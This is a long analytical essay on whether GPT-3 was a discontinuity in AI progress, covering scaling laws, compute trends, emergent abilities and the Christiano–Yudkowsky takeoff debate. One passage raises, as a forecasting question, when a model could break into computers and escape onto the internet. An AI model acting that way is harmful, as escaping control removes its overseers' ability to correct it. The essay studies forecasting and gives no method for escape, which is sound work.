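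The smooth curve of 2020 described one way of training language models, and OpenAI could have reached a lower loss for the same money. GPT-3 was on the trend partly because the models used to establish the trend had the same inefficiency.

The formula also lacks a floor, though some of what people write is unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual correction:

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

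L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size.

The floor also affects how impressive an improvement looks. Suppose the floor is 1.5, and a hundredfold rise in compute lowers the loss from 2.25 to 1.79. The total loss falls by only a fifth, but the avoidable part, above the floor, falls by about three fifths, from 0.75 to 0.29. Kaplan and colleagues similarly wrote that a small step towards the floor might represent a significant gain in quality.

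### The Penn Treebank graph

We can also compare GPT-3's loss with that of earlier models over time. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text long used to compare language models. They chose it because it predates the modern internet, while most other tests of this kind were contained in GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5. The previous record for a model not trained on the benchmark's own text was GPT-2's 35.8.

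In the discussion after the 2021 debate, a commenter posted a graph of record scores on Penn Treebank over the years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* identifies him as Matthew Barnett. He concluded that GPT-3 was a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one, and that ordinary progress would have reached the same score within another year or two.

GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2 and reduced perplexity from 35.8 to 20.5, or loss from 3.58 to 3.02. If GPT-3 was one to two years ahead, as he estimates, that reduction was worth 2¼ to 3¼ years of earlier progress, so perplexity had been falling by 16% to 22% a year. If it was ten years ahead, the level that AI Impacts considers rare, perplexity had been falling by less than 5% a year.

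Barnett suggested that GPT-3 had attracted so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing. Gwern replied that OpenAI had done little more than post the paper, and that many early readers had found it disappointing. He thought GPT-3 mattered because it showed the trend continuing after many people had dismissed simply making models bigger. Barnett withdrew the word "marketing" but answered that a continuing trend is evidence for extrapolating trends, as Christiano recommends.

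Both points are sound. GPT-3 was informative because the trend might have broken, and Kaplan and colleagues had named a point not far beyond GPT-3 where it would break. But people who had expected the trend to hold were right. Gwern's larger complaint was that perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model will have.

Another participant compared the loss curve to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have predicted when the iPhone would arrive from a graph of transistor counts, but people could have inferred that computing would keep changing in surprising ways. The participant thought a falling loss curve deserved to be taken seriously for the same reason.

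Christiano's remark that GPT-3 fitted his expectations is harder to check. Yudkowsky objected that being unsurprised in retrospect isn't enough, and that forecasters should make their predictions publicly beforehand. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and co-wrote both the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers, for having clearly predicted the results.

Christiano instead pointed out that he had moved into practical machine learning, and had worked on language models because he expected powerful systems to learn mostly by imitating people. Kaplan and colleagues thank him for discussions and feedback, so he probably knew about the scaling law before GPT-3 appeared. It is therefore believable that GPT-3 didn't surprise him, but neither he nor Yudkowsky cited a dated forecast that would show whose expectations had been closer.

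### Whether a predicted advance can be a discontinuity

*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a more exact version of this argument. It classifies 12 of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list as having had a "big" discontinuity. Its guess is that closer investigation would confirm about a third of these as large and robust, or roughly 10% of all the technologies. For AI, it raises the figure to about 30%, perhaps because GPT-3 "was maybe a discontinuity for language models".

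One reader objected that OpenAI had noticed a scaling law, tested whether it would still hold, and found that it did. This seemed to the reader "an almost central example of continuous progress" when measured by perplexity.

A second reader thought people should judge GPT-3 by how far it lowered the best perplexity so far and how long its training took, regardless of what law OpenAI believed in.

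The reader who had cited the scaling law then distinguished jumps in spending from jumps in technology. When a developer gets better results by spending more along a known curve, any discontinuity is in the spending. The distinction is useful because people can estimate how much anyone could plausibly spend, and so rule out some jumps in advance. The reader said that AlphaGo had been a jump in spending and predicted that GPT-3 had not been one.

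The Go results only partly support the claim about AlphaGo, because new methods accounted for much of its gain. The claim is much closer to the truth for GPT-3, whose design barely changed from GPT-2's. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that simple networks acquire properties at large scale that people had thought required complicated designs. If so, developers can make some advances by spending more money instead of finding new ideas.

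A third reader pointed out that several of the historical discontinuities AI Impacts found also came from sudden increases in resources. AI Impacts' method counts discontinuities regardless of cause. This reader also thought that asking only about perplexity made discontinuities seem too rare, because a model could be on trend in perplexity and still jump in some other ability that mattered. The reader still agreed that GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in anything of strategic importance.

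The disagreement is partly about whether to measure GPT-3 against compute or the calendar. A researcher inside OpenAI in early 2020 knew both the scaling law and the planned spending, while a government or rival laboratory knew at most the scaling law. But Barnett estimates that GPT-3 arrived only a year or two early by the calendar, so it doesn't count as a discontinuity by either measure.

The reader who favoured separating the two kinds of jump also tried to put a limit on future jumps in spending. The reader imagined a secret US government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, finished the next day at a cost of about $1 trillion. The reader estimated that the largest known projects at the time cost about $100 million, so the secret one would cost 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every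 3.4 months. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes a little under four years, which is too short to count as a discontinuity.

Later data weaken this argument. A 10,000-fold increase takes a little over 13 doublings. In Sevilla and colleagues' trend for the largest systems, compute doubles every 7.5 months to a year, so the jump would equal between eight and 13 years of growth. The secret project could therefore fall on either side of the ten-year threshold. The jump would equal even more years of growth in spending, because part of the growth in compute came from cheaper chips.

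### Whether the spending jumped

The same method gives an estimate for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues published the training compute of several language models. The figure for Gopher, a later model, comes from applying the six-operation rule to its 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute | Increase over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
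| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | – |
| RoBERTa-Large | Facebook | July 2019 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 8 times |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 8 times |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 times |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 times |

GPT-3 came seven months after T5-11B and used nearly ten times as much compute. That is an increase of 3.25 doublings, and how many years of growth it represents depends on the trend it is compared with.

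| Earlier trend | Doubling time | GPT-3's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, BERT-Large to T5-11B | 2 months | None |
| OpenAI's 2018 analysis of large training runs | 3.4 months | 4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues' large systems, shortest estimate | 7.5 months | 17 months |
| The same, longest estimate | 12 months | 32 months |

The reader who had brought up the scaling law guessed that any jump in spending on language models had come in 2018 and 2019, and the first row supports this. Compute rose about 60-fold in the year before T5-11B, and GPT-3 continued at the same pace. But a trend that doubles every two months can't last, because it multiplies compute by 4,000 in two years, so someone who saw the two eightfold steps of 2019 could reasonably have expected growth to slow. The last two rows are not fully independent evidence, because Sevilla and colleagues included GPT-3 when they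 fitted their trend.

The size of GPT-3's increase in compute also depends on the starting point. Google later estimated that training Meena, a chatbot it introduced in January 2020, had taken about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. Measured from Meena, GPT-3's increase is less than threefold in four months, and its lead on Sevilla and colleagues' trend falls to between seven and 14 months. The step was smaller still for AI as a whole, because in 2017 AlphaGo Zero had used two thirds as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-3's training was expensive for a language model, but other laboratories could have afforded it.

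GPT-3 looks more abrupt when measured by parameters. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, from February 2020, had 17 billion, and GPT-3, released about four months later, was ten times larger. One reader of *a prior for technological discontinuities* thought this jump might be a break even from an exponential trend. However, the largest models had already grown from about 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to Turing-NLG's 17 billion, doubling every 2.7 months, and GPT-3 was only about half a year ahead of that pace. Parameters are also a poor measure of progress, since Chinchilla later outperformed a model four times its size.

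The apparent pause in compute growth after GPT-3 was partly a delay in publication. Such a pause would be expected if GPT-3 had used up several years of growth at once. Gopher was published 19 months after GPT-3 and used only 1.6 times as much compute, while a doubling time of 7.5 months implies nearly six times. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, summarising Gopher in the Alignment Newsletter, described its algorithms as very similar to those of the GPT series. But DeepMind had trained Gopher in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 appeared, and kept it private for a year. Over those seven months, the trend implies 1.9-fold growth, close to the actual 1.6-fold.

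### Trends drawn afterwards

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on the Penn Treebank and a similar test, WikiText. They estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, and found that growth in compute had contributed even more to progress.

At that rate, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, while the compute used rose roughly 130-fold. Counted in doublings, about four fifths of the combined gain came from more compute. The split is very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues' 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from two to 22 months. With a halving time of 22 months, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6, and with one of two months, by a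 factor of 180. GPT-3's close resemblance to GPT-2 suggests a factor towards the low end of that range. By contrast, more compute alone explains AlphaGo Zero's gain only under generous assumptions.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, published a measure in 2025 that covers both GPT-2 and GPT-3. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put this at about two seconds for GPT-2 and about nine for GPT-3, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Going from two seconds to nine takes a little over two doublings, or about 15 months at that rate. GPT-3 came out about 15 months after GPT-2, so it was on trend by this measure.

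This is a weak test, because the two models are among the very few points METR had from before 2022, so METR partly fitted the line to them. Tasks that take a person a few seconds are also very different from the software projects METR uses for newer models. If GPT-3's true figure had been 20 seconds instead of nine, it would have been about eight months ahead of the line. With so few early points, nobody could tell such a lead from measurement error.

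METR's trend also shows that AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity is harder to meet when progress is fast. At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings. To be that far ahead in 2020, GPT-3 would have had to complete tasks that take a person about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. A model could be three or four years ahead of this trend, enough to surprise almost everyone, and still fall far short of the threshold.

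## GPT-3's new abilities and whether they appeared suddenly

GPT-3's prediction error fell roughly as OpenAI's scaling law implied, but most of the people it impressed in 2020 were impressed by its abilities. After reading a few examples, it could answer trivia questions, unscramble words and add three-digit numbers, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Some of these abilities had improved steadily with model size, while others were almost absent from the smaller models. If abilities can appear suddenly while prediction error falls smoothly, the error curve is a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do.

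### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues tested few-shot learning instead. They wrote a prompt with some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continued the text without any change to its parameters. They also tried prompts with one solved example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

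OpenAI trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on the same amount of text. The table gives few-shot scores, in percent, for the five largest. The smallest of the five is about the size of GPT-2.

| Task | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 32.1 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
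| Easier anagrams | 9.9 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 9.2 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| Word in Context (guessing scores 50) | 53.0 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 51.1 | 55.3 |

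The TriviaQA score rose with each increase in model size, and GPT-3's 71% was higher than the score of any fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up. Scores on most tasks in the paper rose more like TriviaQA's than like arithmetic's. Scores on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, hardly improved.

GPT-3's ability to write news articles that pass as real, one of its most publicised, also came gradually. OpenAI asked about 80 people per model to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model, about 60% for the middle sizes and 52% for GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing.

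Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised sums by searching its training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and 2,000 of their subtraction problems. They found only 17 of the additions and two of the subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which they took as evidence that it was calculating. One reader objected that someone who had memorised only single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. *Language Model Behavior*, a 2023 survey, reports that language models do arithmetic much better with numbers that are common in their training text. GPT-3 had probably learned part of a procedure and applied it unreliably to longer numbers.

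### Readers who found the paper disappointing

Days after the GPT-3 paper came out, nostalgebraist, a blogger who had written a lot about GPT-2, called it "a disappointing paper". In the blogger's view, a larger model was no fundamental advance, because GPT-2 had shown that simply enlarging a language model works surprisingly well, and everyone knew that by 2020. GPT-3 also did only moderately well on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, scoring 72 against 89 for the best fine-tuned model.

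nostalgebraist doubted that few-shot learning was really learning. A model that knows ordinary addition needs an example or two to see what the task is, and the fiftieth example tells it nothing new. The detailed scores partly support this. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model got 73% right with one example and only 55.5% with 50. GPT-3 itself did benefit from extra examples on three-digit addition, going from 65.5% with one to 80.4% with 50. nostalgebraist was more impressed by a test in which GPT-3 read the definition of an invented word and used it in a sentence, but OpenAI had tried this only about half a dozen times.

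Other readers thought this missed the point, because OpenAI had in effect predicted that larger models would keep gaining abilities, and the prediction had come true. One of them had heard the idea before without quite believing it, and went from 60% to 90% confident that language models could keep scaling. nostalgebraist replied that the average improved but results varied greatly by task, with many scores flat or erratic as the models grew. That reply undercuts the charge that GPT-3 was merely more of the same, because if scores follow such different paths, you can't tell which will rise just from knowing that a model is bigger.

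### How large the arithmetic jump was

The last two columns of the table make the improvement in arithmetic look more sudden than it was, because OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a more than 13-fold gap. If the odds of a correct three-digit addition rose by the same factor with each doubling in size, models of 26, 52 and 104 billion parameters would have scored about 20%, 41% and 66%. A commenter on the 2021 takeoff debate argued more generally that most abilities follow an S-shaped curve, but developers enlarge their models in such big steps that a single step can move a model halfway up the curve.

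The change from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters is harder to explain this way, since it only doubled the model's size. In the test of 2,000 three-digit additions, the number of correct answers rose from 18 to 168. The previous increase in size, which was proportionally somewhat larger, had added three correct answers.

The six smaller models' results were a faint sign of GPT-3's arithmetic ability. From the smallest to the 6.7-billion-parameter model, correct answers rose from three to 18 in addition and from one to 21 in subtraction. Extending those trends in the odds of a correct answer to GPT-3's size gives scores of about 4% in addition and 11% in subtraction, but GPT-3 scored 80% and 94%. On those trends, matching its scores would have taken a model nearly 30,000 times larger than GPT-3 for addition and about 540 times larger for subtraction.

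Those factors are about nine doublings for subtraction and 15 for addition. On Sevilla and colleagues' trend for large AI systems, with a doubling every 7.5 to 12 months, they equal six to nine years of progress in subtraction and nine to 15 in addition. Language models had been growing much faster since 2018, and at that rate the factors equal only two to three years. All these figures extrapolate very far from a handful of correct answers, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-3's arithmetic was more than ten years ahead of trend. It could have been, even though GPT-3 reached its prediction error only a year or two early.

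Someone who had tested OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model would have been much less surprised by GPT-3's arithmetic, since the smaller model already got half of the two-digit additions right. The jump also mattered little in itself, because pocket calculators already add three-digit numbers perfectly.

### Gwern's case against perplexity

Gwern's larger complaint in 2021 was about Barnett's graph of record scores on the Penn Treebank, which put GPT-3 one to two years ahead. He thought the graph measured the wrong thing, because nobody wants low perplexity for its own sake, though he did not dispute the graph itself.

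He used bits per character, another way of expressing the same prediction error. He wrote that nothing about a score of 0.80 explains why a model with that score is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. People learned what each score meant by building the model and trying it. Even OpenAI's staff, who believed in scaling, could not have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would start at about a billion parameters.

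Gwern then imagined asking a forecaster who relies on the graph at what score a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, and when it will solve a well-known test of common sense. Other questions were whether few-shot learning starts at 100 million parameters or at 100 billion, which ability comes next, and how low the score must go before a model can support a multi-billion-dollar company. The forecaster can't answer any of these, and can only say where the line will be and how much computing it will take to get there.

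He also suggested that the line is smooth because perplexity averages over all the text a model is tested on, and so may combine hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each with its own plateau and sudden rise. As a rough illustration, suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 80%. The loss on those tokens falls by 6.7, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000067. Under OpenAI's scaling law, the whole improvement in average loss from the 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 was about 0.25. A model could therefore learn arithmetic suddenly without visibly changing the curve.

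Gwern thought trend lines worked better for Go, where the Elo rating measures what programmers want. A forecaster can draw a horizontal line at the best professional's rating and estimate when programs will cross it. Nobody knows where to draw such a line for perplexity, except perhaps at the level where a model predicts text as well as a person, by which point a warning would be too late.

Yudkowsky accused gradualists of something like a shell game. He said that when an ability jumps, they point to an underlying quantity that rose smoothly, then tell people to expect the effects of very powerful AI to be smooth too. He granted that smooth trends would probably exist until the end of the world. Someone who had watched the same thing happen on several other planets could use those trends to predict every important threshold, but nobody has that experience. For example, Hans Moravec correctly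 forecast when a $10 million supercomputer would reach a certain speed, but nobody could tell from his forecast when human-level AI would be built.

### What the gradualists answered

Christiano rejected the claim that his view covered only abstract measures. He was happy to forecast what jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it and how it would score on existing benchmarks, and he said Yudkowsky should propose better measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. Another reply was that people who work on language models usually extrapolate the task scores they care about, rather than relying on perplexity alone. On TriviaQA, for example, scores had been rising by about ten points with each step in model size, and a forecaster who expected smaller gains near the top would have come close to GPT-3's 71%. The same method would have failed badly for three-digit addition.

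A defender of the gradual view also cited Google's chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They averaged the two percentages and plotted the result against perplexity for different versions of the model. A straight line accounted for 93% of the variation in scores. This surprised the researchers because other automatic measures had matched human judgments poorly. The best version scored 72%, or 79% with additional filtering and tuning, compared with 86% for people.

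Meena is good evidence that perplexity can track something people notice. But the rating averages hundreds of judgments about ordinary conversation, so, like perplexity, it would hide a jump in one skill. All the points on the graph also came from versions of one chatbot. The graph couldn't have shown whether a much better model could write programs, for example.

Barnett found it "a bit suspicious" that the things said to jump were hard to measure, while those that improved smoothly were easy to measure. He accepted that GPT-3's arithmetic was an exception, and that anyone who searches enough measures afterwards will find some jumps. But he did not expect jumps to be common enough to make extrapolation useless. Another participant challenged Gwern and Yudkowsky to name in advance an ability they expected to jump, say how to measure the jump, and offer a bet.

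Yudkowsky admitted that it was much harder to choose the right milestone beforehand than to say afterwards that GPT-3 had become useful without retraining. He asked Christiano to predict the headlines of the next five years instead. Gwern likewise asked Barnett to describe the best AI of November 2023, then two years away. Barnett conceded much of Gwern's point by saying that forecasting a model's measured performance was different from, and much easier than, forecasting which abilities it would have.

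Neither side had made the forecasts it wanted from the other. Barnett argued that the lack of predictions counts against gradualists only if they had tried to predict GPT-3's abilities and failed. His opponent replied that such forecasts would be worth a lot of money, so if nobody makes them, they are probably too hard to make. That is a reasonable inference about 2021, but it also gives us reason to doubt anyone who was confident that the next important ability would arrive in a jump.

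### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays close to the level of guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

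Word in Context became one of their best examples. GPT-3 had failed at it, and its scores had stayed flat as the model grew. Brown and colleagues suspected that the design was at fault and suggested training a different kind of model. nostalgebraist also thought bigger models were unlikely to catch up with fine-tuning on this task. These doubts about scaling proved wrong when Google's PaLM, without the change of design, scored clearly above chance with 540 billion parameters after failing with 62 billion.

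The same ability can appear at different scales in different models. GPT-3 models began to do simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion and about four times as much compute. One group found that training models to follow instructions helped only at around 100 billion parameters, but another group soon got it to work with smaller models of a different design.

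These graphs also plot abilities against compute, while the takeoff debate is about time. Many of the abilities appear over a roughly tenfold increase in compute, which takes two to three years on the trend for large systems. However, one developer can make that increase in a single step, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most emergent abilities were a "mirage" created by the choice of score. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step. Its chance of completing the task is then its chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

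| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement can look sudden when a model gets credit only if every step of a long task is correct. A rise from 50% to 70% accuracy per step barely changes the score, and the next rise, from 70% to 95%, looks like a jump. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo redrew many of the published curves with scores that give partial credit and found mostly smooth improvement. They allowed that some of the jumps might be real.

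The same calculation applies to GPT-3's three-digit additions. If an answer has three digits and each is equally hard, the success rate per digit is the cube root of the score. For the four largest models, that gives 20%, 21%, 44% and 93%. The rise from 44% to 93% took nearly four doublings in size, so it no longer looks like a jump. But the success rate still more than doubled between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, after barely changing between the two smaller models. The choice of score explains most of the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, though probably not all of it. OpenAI reported only one model of each size, so the 13-billion-parameter model may have been unusually good by chance.

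Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were close to guessing, so the scores had hidden some progress. They added that the improvement in loss didn't let anyone predict when the scores would start to rise, and that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests.

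### Thresholds that survive a change of score

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, examined multiple-choice exams more closely. They tested models at many points during training, measuring accuracy and two scores that change continuously. One was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities it gave to all the answers. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain value.

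Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability as one that models have only when their loss is low enough, rather than only when they are large enough. Both sides can use this result. It gives gradualists the link that Gwern said was missing between the smooth curve and the abilities, and a developer who knows the threshold can estimate when a new model will reach it. But people find the threshold by watching some model cross it, so the method doesn't help with abilities that no model yet has. The threshold is also a bend in the curve, where improvement begins, and improvement after it can still be gradual.

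Some thresholds follow from a model's structure. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, and some problems need a minimum number of consecutive steps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) reports a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong argument against the mirage explanation, because changing how a task is scored can't give a model an ability that its structure rules out.

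GPT-3's arithmetic fits this idea loosely. Three of OpenAI's smaller models had 24 layers, and all scored about 4% on two-digit addition, although the largest had almost four times as many parameters as the smallest. The two models with 32 layers scored 9% and 12%, the one with 40 scored 55.5%, and GPT-3, with 96, scored 100%. Across the three 24-layer models, the TriviaQA score doubled from 16% to 32%. Perhaps knowing facts depends mainly on size, while carrying digits depends on depth. Results from these eight models can't establish that, because the deeper models were also larger and the retrieval task was artificial.

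*Evidence of Phase Transitions* looked for sudden changes in small language models using several continuous measures, including the word lengths and vocabulary of their output. Several of these measures changed abruptly together, which is hard to explain by the choice of any one measure. However, a sudden change in word lengths does not show that important abilities also change suddenly.

Researchers still disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes abilities that appear suddenly at a certain scale, but also gives the objection that they disappear when the score is smooth. The disagreement is partly about the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether it should apply to an ability that improves abruptly on a pass-or-fail test but gradually on a finer one. *Why are LLMs'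 abilities emergent?* (2025) suggests that the shape of the score matters less than how it relates to mastering the task. A model that gets two out of three digits right doesn't help someone who needs a correct sum, but the digit score is useful to someone who wants warning that the ability is developing.

### When GPT-3 began to earn money

In 2020 OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 through an API. A commenter who sided with Gwern used this as an example of a jump that perplexity could not predict. If GPT-3 was the first successful commercial model of its kind, revenue from such models rose suddenly after years at zero. Perplexity clearly mattered, since a model with GPT-2's perplexity could not have earned that money, but nobody knew beforehand how low it had to be before customers would pay.

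Barnett replied that every new product goes from no revenue to some. He expected the revenue to grow fairly smoothly after that, and saw no sign that AI was different from other products in this way. AI Impacts excludes first steps from zero for the same reason. The commenter agreed about the smooth growth but thought it was the less interesting part. The economic value of horses also followed mostly smooth trends, which started or turned when people domesticated horses, invented stirrups and replaced horses with cars. Understanding that history requires explaining those turning points.

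The commenter is right that the start of a trend can be its most informative part. But a first sale is a large jump only if the product is already important when it goes on sale. GPT-3's first revenue was tiny compared with the software industry's, and companies had long made money from machine translation and search. Yudkowsky worries about an AI whose first use would be enough to change the world, and GPT-3's commercial debut had a far smaller effect.

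### What each side would count as sudden

Christiano and AI Impacts would call an ability sudden only if people already cared about the measure used, the measure had enough history to extrapolate, and the result was many years ahead of that extrapolation. TriviaQA and Meena's ratings show no such jump. Arithmetic might be far enough above its trend, but people weren't relying on language models for it. A better candidate would be a model that did a paid job well when the previous year's best model could do almost none of it, even counting partial credit.

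Gwern and Yudkowsky care more about whether anyone foresaw the ability. On their test, an ability is sudden if it makes a practical difference and nobody could have said at what loss, size or date it would arrive. Few-shot learning met both conditions. PaLM's success at Word in Context met only the second, because it made little practical difference. An ability can easily pass this test when nobody has tried to forecast it. The evidence against the gradual view would be much stronger if forecasters studied the smaller models carefully, published their probabilities and were badly wrong. Anyone extrapolating from the six smallest GPT-3 models, for example, would have been badly wrong about three-digit addition.

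## What jumps in these systems can show about takeoff

DeepMind's Go programs ended up roughly ten years ahead of the old trend. This is evidence for a sudden takeoff only if the conditions that let one laboratory get so far ahead in Go still hold when AI nears human ability at most work. Christiano thinks they won't, because few people wrote Go programs and little money depended on them. Yudkowsky doubts we can learn much about general AI from past rates of progress. In 2021 they had only fairly weak systems to argue from. The events of 2026 are closer to takeoff, and include a wave of solved mathematical problems and detailed figures on how much AI speeds up AI research.

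### Small fields and industries

In the 2021 discussions, Christiano started from the observations that making a technology good usually takes a lot of work, and that more people do that work when the technology could earn more money. When few people work in a field, good ideas go unused for years, and one well-funded team can use several at once. In a crowded field, somebody has usually taken the easy steps already, so each new advance is small compared with what came before it.

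Christiano agreed that inventions can appear abruptly, but he said they start out too poor to matter much. The Wright brothers' aircraft had to get far better before it was important, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. Yudkowsky offered the atomic bomb as a counterexample. Christiano accepted it as the most extreme case he knew, but pointed out that building it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He still thought it fell well short of the jump Yudkowsky expected from AI.

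He also ranked several areas of AI from least to most crowded, starting with learning Atari games from very little play, followed by language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to AI that transforms the world to be far more crowded than any of these. He estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. Computer Go before AlphaGo belongs near the least crowded end, where his account allows large jumps.

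Christiano conceded that if AI improving AI was like AlphaZero, "then it would happen extremely fast". He didn't expect it to be, because big jumps are rare and become rarer as a technology gains importance. So the two men agree that progress would be very fast if AI research worked like self-play, but disagree about whether it does. AlphaZero got an exact result from every game, and each game took little compute. Testing an idea about AI can take a large training run, and people may still disagree about whether the idea worked.

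Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the discussions, added that takeoff could be very fast without a jump. AI that helps improve AI software and chips can make progress keep accelerating. A single algorithm that leaps ahead with no worse versions before it would be a "separate, additional miracle" happening at just the same time.

### Where one field ends and another begins

Christiano's predictions depend on what counts as a field. One critic pointed out that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After any jump, a defender of the theory can define the field narrowly enough to cover only the successful invention and call it neglected. Even after a sudden takeoff, someone could say that AI had been crowded but the decisive technique, "Technology X", had not.

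Defenders of the theory replied that progress should look jumpier in narrower areas, because jumps in small areas average out over a large one. Christiano would be surprised if a neglected technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He thinks this happens but accounts for a minority of progress. The critic answered that averaging can hide what matters most. The atomic bomb might be a modest advance if averaged over all military technology, yet its effects were enormous.

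The critic also suggested that Christiano had cause and effect backwards. Perhaps a field attracts crowds because it offers many small, profitable improvements, while a field that needs one large insight stays small because few people can contribute. In that case, the crowd now working on AI shows what kind of progress is available today, but doesn't rule out a large insight later. History is hard to use to settle this, because crowded fields progress smoothly on both accounts.

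Christiano replied that people would see Technology X coming. A new technique usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important area people invest in it well before it catches up, so an observer can plot the progress of both and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He made an exception for large private projects, which may work in secret for years, so that outsiders see a jump where the staff saw steady progress. AlphaGo was partly such a project, though he thought these surprises were becoming rarer.

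Yudkowsky worries more that general AI will come from a neglected area of research. He imagined an investor who wants fast animals and backs cheetahs. Early humans would have looked like a bad investment until they built vehicles, and by then they had already taken over the planet. The research that leads to general AI might earn little until very late, while the money goes into more profitable kinds of robot. Christiano agreed that his view depended on the decisive research being in the mainstream. But he said that investors would not have to wait until general AI makes a good robot, because an AI that is mediocre at research is already very valuable to researchers.

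### Trends drawn afterwards

Yudkowsky's more basic complaint was that people can find a smooth graph for almost anything after it has happened. He suggested that even nuclear weapons would look ordinary on some graph, perhaps one of destruction against the whole industry's spending. A commenter similarly argued that if DeepMind had plotted the Elo rating of its own programs inside its London office from 2014 to 2018, the line would have been continuous, even though AlphaGo's result looked abrupt to everyone else. Such a graph might be accurate, but it would not have warned anyone outside the office.

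He also rejected using the history of technology to estimate how likely a jump in AI is. He compared it to someone near the dawn of humanity measuring how often earlier adaptations had helped an animal in many environments at once. His colleague Rob Bensinger argued that the impact of the first nuclear weapon depended on the physics of chain reactions, and that the history of steam engines and telescopes had almost no bearing on it.

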